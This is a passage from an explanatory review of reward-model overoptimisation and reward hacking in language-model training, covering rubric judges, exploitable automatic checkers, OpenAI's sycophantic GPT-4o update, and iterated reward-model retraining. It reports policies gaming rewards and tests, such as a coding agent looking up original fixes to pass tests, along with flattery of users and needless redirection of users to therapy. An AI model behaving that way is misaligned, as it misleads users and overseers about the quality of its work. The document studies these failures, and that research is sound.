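They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold score rose almost linearly with √log M. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for M itself, although log M fitted equally well. If the gain is proportional to √log M, a tenfold increase from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only 12%. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting of saved answers, so they do not show whether the rule holds when a policy is trained.

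Evidence is mixed on whether testing a reward model on fixed data predicts how robust it will be. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss were equally robust. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported a much looser connection in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that compared two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge was a larger model trained on Reddit votes.

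Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with that judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the untrained version of the same judge reached 542.

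The gold judge also answered immediately, and it had the same type of training as the other judges that did. Those judges may share some of its blind spots, which would favour the policies trained against them. When Raychev and colleagues tried a different gold judge, the results were inconclusive. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already bigger than the policy.

Developers also use a judge that checks each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much, as the "gold" judge to score answers to a separate set of questions. The gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold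 score fell from about 67% near step 200 to 46% at step 600.

A stricter judge would give lower marks throughout, so strictness alone cannot explain why one curve falls while the other rises. The curves could diverge this way if the gold judge's errors changed as the policy changed, but Yang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the later answers had become more uniform and template-like.

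Leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step softened the decline, because no single shortcut was rewarded every time. On science questions, policies trained this way finished at about 53% instead of 46%. A stronger judge also helps, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even a stronger judge wrongly credited some of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training.

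### Training against automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against unit tests. These checks also make mistakes, though they seem harder to fool. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 19.4% of 873 programming attempts from a real training set passed their tests even though the code behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the task described.

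Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts a share f of bad answers and rejects a share g of good ones, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − f − g. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a fifth of the signal. The policy still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors, though some models tolerated much less error.

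A mistake that the policy can learn to trigger is more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such mistakes into a check for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 64% with the first and 0.6% with the second, compared with 86% for an accurate check.

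Starting a correct solution with "Certainly" does not make it wrong, so the policy kept solving many of the problems. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the policy had little left to learn from it. The word "python" led the policy to write code it could not run and then make up a number, so training rewarded a method that did not work.

The damage depended on how often the policy already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought. The check's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. When the check accepted the word only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

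*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested naturally occurring mistakes and found little harm. The study trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass about 105 per task. The study repeated this comparison five times, training for 400 steps each time.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the copy trained on the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better than the copy trained on the weak ones, and the study ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, though the untrained model already produced the same kinds of faulty program, and they did not become more common during training. This is inflation without reversal, and two other small models gave similar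 results.

The table shows how soon problems appeared in these and other experiments.

| Fixed score | What happened | Training step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic check that accepts near misses | Almost every answer rewarded, progress stalls | By about 50 | Egashira and colleagues |
| Language model that marks answers right or wrong | 5 of 10 runs collapse, mostly into empty answers | Within about 170 | Gupta and Joshi |
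| Medical rubric | Gold score starts to fall | About 240 | Yang and colleagues |
| Logic-puzzle check | True score stalls while the check's score rises | About 250 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model trained to check mathematics | Its score separates from the true one | About 450 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak unit tests | No measurable harm | Up to 400 | Zhang |

Steps differ in size between experiments, so this is only a rough comparison. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

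Weak tests do more damage when the policy has ways around them. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's researchers trained a coding agent that could search through files and sometimes the internet. By the end, it passed the tests on about 69% of tasks from three benchmarks, but it used a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, in roughly two-fifths of those cases. The share of tasks it solved without shortcuts fell sharply late in training, while the pass rate stayed high. A second agent, which lost reward when a monitor flagged a shortcut, solved 61% of the tasks and was almost never flagged. The comparison may make the second agent look better than it is, because the researchers used the same monitor to train it and to count its shortcuts.

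Task length may partly explain why Zhang found so little harm. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between passing the visible tests and completing a programming task grows with the size of the program. The gap was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear.

A developer cannot measure any of this from the training reward alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with three interpretations of a single training record. In one, every accepted answer is correct. In each of the other two, a different group of the accepted answers is wrong. The record is the same in all three cases, so the developer has to check the answers independently to tell which interpretation is right.

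### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April 2025, recognised the problem within two days, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and describes an update that added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

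Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures whether users like an answer will miss much the same problems as a reward based on whether they like it.

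The episode shows that a flawed reward can affect a widely used product and that ordinary checks can miss the effect. It does not show the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. OpenAI published no trusted scores from different stages of training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality peaked and then declined. OpenAI also changed the mix of rewards and other parts of the training, rather than training for longer against the same reward. Lambert goes further than OpenAI and says the user-feedback signal "overpowered the primary rewards".

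OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Engineers compared answers to the same problems and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76% of the datasets they checked. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins too.

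## Retraining the reward model between rounds

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by removing a reward. When a reward model becomes unreliable, a developer can also replace it with one trained on the policy's latest answers, much as Numerai changed its scoring rules after entrants adapted to them.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is an early account of doing this repeatedly with a chat model. The cycle has four steps:

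1. Train a policy against the current reward model.
2. Have the policy write pairs of answers, and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer.
3. Add these comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model on them.
4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, then return to step 2.

Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week. It believed its reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had seen too few very good answers. To test this, it split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy trained against one of these models scored equally well on both at first, but later scored lower on the other model.

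Anthropic then trained two more policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model learned only from comparisons between answers from early models. The second learned from a mix in which a third of the comparisons came from early models, a third from best-of-n sampling, and a third from policies trained in earlier rounds. The people Anthropic hired to compare answers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The number of comparisons was the same, so the benefit came from using newer answers.

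### Which errors should disappear

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·log d), to predict what this cycle would achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

gold score = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining the reward model between rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score, where k is the number of rounds. If a is 0.5, b is 0.25 and d is 2.7, the gold score is 0.68 with one round, 1.15 with two and 1.62 with four.

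The added term depends on b but not on a. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal errors, which arise when the policy's answers are unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the original comparisons, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers. The policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. If people compare some of those answers, the next reward model can learn where the benefit stops.

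The constant a partly reflects regressional errors, the random mistakes that a reward model makes even on familiar kinds of answer. A new reward model makes new random mistakes, and the next policy selects for those. Retraining the reward model should therefore reduce extremal errors but not regressional ones. When a reader of the forum post doubted that the effects separate cleanly, leogao replied that the simplest kind of random noise does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

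The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. If it did, and each round ran to its own peak, four rounds would gain four times as much as one, and the total gain would keep growing without limit as rounds were added. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but left finding that number to others.

### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the cycle for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a gold model in place of human raters. They took their instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 for such experiments. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

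In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They ran almost every version eight times with different random seeds.

They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

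| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | All rounds, an equal sample from each round, or the latest round only | All rounds did best; a sample did slightly better than the latest round |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average of all their scores, the lowest of their scores, or a model with their average parameters | Little difference between the latest and the averages |
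| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most reliable |

The choice of reward model mattered more when the researchers used models with 160 million parameters. At this size, using the average or lowest score from several reward models worked nearly as well by the fourth round as training one reward model on all the comparisons. Training on all the comparisons takes more compute each round, but using several reward models adds compute to every step of policy training.

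The next table shows the gold score in each round for the most reliable design and the least reliable one. The first round is the same in both.

| Round | Restart from the original policy, keep all comparisons | Continue from the latest policy, sample the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls below zero once KL divergence passes about 200 | Same |
| 2 | Higher than in round 1 | Overoptimises again |
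| 3 | Higher again | Average never rises above zero |
| 4 | Highest, but with little further gain | Average never rises above zero |

In the reliable design, overoptimisation shrinks because each new set of comparisons covers the kinds of answer that the last policy learned to write. Wolf and colleagues checked this by comparing the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's. The two distributions grew more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the reward model's training data, then diverged once the policy moved past them. They diverged fastest in the first round.

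The gains diminish partly because each new reward model has fewer large errors left to correct. Better answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for answers from early models, but only 67% of the time for answers from policies trained in later rounds.

### Starting again or carrying on

A policy that restarts from the original loses what it learned in the previous round, including any bad habits. Only the reward model improves from one round to the next. Each new policy has the same 6,000 steps to make all its progress, which limits how much it can improve.

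A policy that continues training from one round to the next keeps both its progress and its damage. Overoptimisation tends to leave it with a narrow range of answers, and reinforcement learning can only favour the better answers among those the policy writes. If it has almost stopped writing good ones, even an accurate reward model has little to reward. Comparisons between its answers are also less informative, because the two answers in a pair are often alike. Anthropic worried about this loss of variety, and collected answers from several stages of training and several rounds at once.

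The blended option starts each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. It improved steadily on average, but the runs with the worst early damage did not recover. It did much better with the larger reward models, probably because they caused less damage in the first place. Wolf and colleagues think that with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting.

### Whether the prediction held

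The results support the prediction about extremal errors. Retraining helped most at high KL divergence, where the first policy's gold score had collapsed. It prevented the collapse even when each reward model learned from only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the growing amount of data cannot fully explain the benefit. The diminishing gains also fit the prediction, since log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four.

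The prediction about regressional errors remains untested, because Wolf and colleagues did not estimate a and b for each round to see whether a stayed the same. In their best design, a might well have risen, because a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons should make fewer random mistakes than one trained on 1,000. Some overoptimisation persisted after four rounds in every design, but regressional errors alone could not cause it, because they slow the rise of the gold score without reversing it.

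That design also departs from the formula's assumptions, because the policy restarts each time and the distances do not accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the latest policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues had in mind, but it did worst. Their formula assumes that each round offers the same potential gain as the last, so it leaves out the lasting harm one bad round can do.

### When retraining does not help

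Retraining can even entrench an error. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy influences the next reward model because it writes the answers used to train that model. In their simulation with a known target, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away, although they retrained the reward model 4,000 times. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the target, and a larger one helped substantially. They also kept training the same policy from round to round and trained the reward model on only the 50 most recent examples. These choices resemble the less reliable ones in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

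One proposed remedy is to penalise answers that the reward model currently overrates. A developer doesn't know which answers those are, but can compare the last two versions of the reward model. If the newer version gives an answer a lower score, the old score was probably too high, and the new one may be too. In a test with a small Llama model, a judge preferred this method's answers in 242 cases and those from ordinary retraining in 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences, which developers don't have, won more clearly, by 440 to 256.

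In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a reward model for mental-health counselling trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' judgments. They listed the tricks a policy had learned, such as asking several questions at once, and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the answer without any of the tricks always won. A policy trained against the new reward model still improved and then declined on an outside benchmark, and it learned mostly different tricks.

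This test of retraining is less demanding than it looks, because nobody judged the new pairs afresh and the winning answers had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. Any blind spot missing from the list could therefore carry over. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5% before retraining to 78.6% after, and that figure alone would not have shown a developer which tricks the new model was vulnerable to.

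Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent answers and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model then checked every answer for the listed habits. The researchers tried this on counselling and on short stories:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
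|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties slowed the decline but may not have stopped it, since both final scores were below their peaks. They also work only after a habit has appeared often enough for a model to detect it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with a better-hidden form of the same problem.

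Wolf and colleagues discuss when the cycle would settle down. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy trained against it would produce the same reward model. One theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning does not ensure this, since a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one.

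### How often developers renew their rewards

Developers publish little about how they retrain reward models between rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated rounds can greatly improve a model, but notes that the projects' data and training details are not fully public. Anthropic's weekly schedule dates from 2022 and may not reflect current practice.

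Some developers never retrain the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, used an existing public reward model and no new human judgments. It added a length penalty and checked the reward on a separate set of prompts every five steps, but a check that uses the same reward model will miss that model's errors.

A fixed reward can last when the task has clear right answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on mathematics against a frozen model that estimates whether a solution will turn out to be correct. Over 310 steps, the frozen model's ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones did not decline significantly in any run that trained normally. It did decline in one run where the policy had almost stopped finishing its solutions, because the unfinished solutions were unlike anything the frozen model had learned from. A developer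 could monitor this ranking on a small set of checked answers and retrain the reward model only when the ranking gets worse.

### The cost of asking people again

Every full round needs new human judgments. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the repeated cycle effective but "expensive and time-consuming". One four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, but their policies were tiny and a model replaced the human raters. The whole experiment needed many such runs.

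Reusing raters' old judgments reduces the need for new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward, while ordinary training stagnated. But the method cannot help with a kind of answer that is missing from the original comparisons, because it only reweights them.

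More judgments also help only if they are good. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' answers, even with a shared and calibrated set of criteria. More raters will average out random disagreement, but if they all tend to make the same mistake, more judgments will teach the reward model that mistake more accurately. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Fresh comparisons from the same viewpoint would not have corrected it, because the raters still could not see that the hand was missing the ball. Neither Wolf and colleagues' experiment nor Gao and colleagues' includes this problem.

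A reward model can also go wrong because raters were asked the wrong question. At one stage, whenever users expressed any displeasure, Anthropic's models told them to seek therapy. For conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic had asked raters to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like. Collecting more data of the same kind would not have filled this gap. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask raters for the best answer instead.
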